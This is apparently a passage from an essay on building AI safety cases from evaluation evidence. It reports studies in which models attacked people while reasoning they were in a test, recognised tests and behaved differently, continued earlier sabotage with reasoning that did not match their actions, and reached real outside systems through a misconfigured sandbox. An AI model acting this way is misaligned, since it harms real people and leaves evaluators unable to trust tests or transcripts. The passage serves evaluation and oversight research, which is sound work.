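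Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

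Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count behaviour like these attacks as important evidence, even when the model believes nobody is real. They are right, because a model that wrongly concludes in a test that real people are simulated could do the same in ordinary use. The model made this mistake in the July test, where the maintainer was real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In the October investigation, AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested. Better training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

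A confirmation measure shows how much depends on the answer. Let c be the claim that the model would not attack in use, and e a test without an attack. Suppose that a safe model always passes, and that a dangerous model attacks in the test unless it recognises it. If it recognises 10 per cent of tests, the Kemeny-Oppenheim value of a clean result is

(1 − 0.10) / (1 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82

If it recognises 90 per cent, the value falls to

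(1 − 0.90) / (1 + 0.90) ≈ 0.05

As with the faulty test oracle, running the same test a thousand times would help less than finding out how often recognition happens.

#### Supporting the side claim

The case therefore needs a side claim that the model either could not tell the test from real use or would have behaved the same if it could. A writer might try to support this by reading the model's reasoning, which developers can record. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview considered that it might be under test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests. The share was higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown, so the side claim was weakest in the scenarios for which a case would most need it.

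A model's words are also an unreliable guide to its actions. AISI examined cases in which models continued sabotage begun earlier in their history. Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions in 65 per cent of its cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not notice one.

Evaluators can instead change the clues and see whether the behaviour changes. If a model attacks as rarely in a close copy of its normal working environment as in a crude simulation, recognition probably matters little. If attacks become more common as realism increases, the results from the crude simulation should not support R3 at all.

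Making a test more realistic can also be dangerous, because the test may reach real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Before each run, someone could have checked the assumption that the test environment had no internet access.

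### Moving the evidence into use

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that pre-release evaluation can no longer be the main means of control. It wants developers to make more use of staged release, monitoring models in use, handling incidents and renewing permission to operate. This criticism applies to the 2024 template, which relies on pre-release tests for its branch about conventional attacks and uses monitoring only to support its branch about novel attacks.

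A staged release lets a writer begin with a narrow top claim, for example that the model is adequately safe for 500 approved companies over three months (the figures are invented). Records from those months can then support a wider claim. Extending the claim still needs a warrant, because approved companies are less likely to misuse the model than criminals are, and three months without an incident is weak evidence about a rare event. For serious harms, developers also cannot wait for accidents to provide evidence, so they would have to count earlier signs, such as attempted attacks that a safeguard stopped.

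The value of such records as evidence depends on how well they are searched for incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which a model had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Staff found this set while preparing material for an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious. A writer who cites this search as evidence needs a claim about how often it misses an incident, which the company could test by planting transcripts that contain known incidents.
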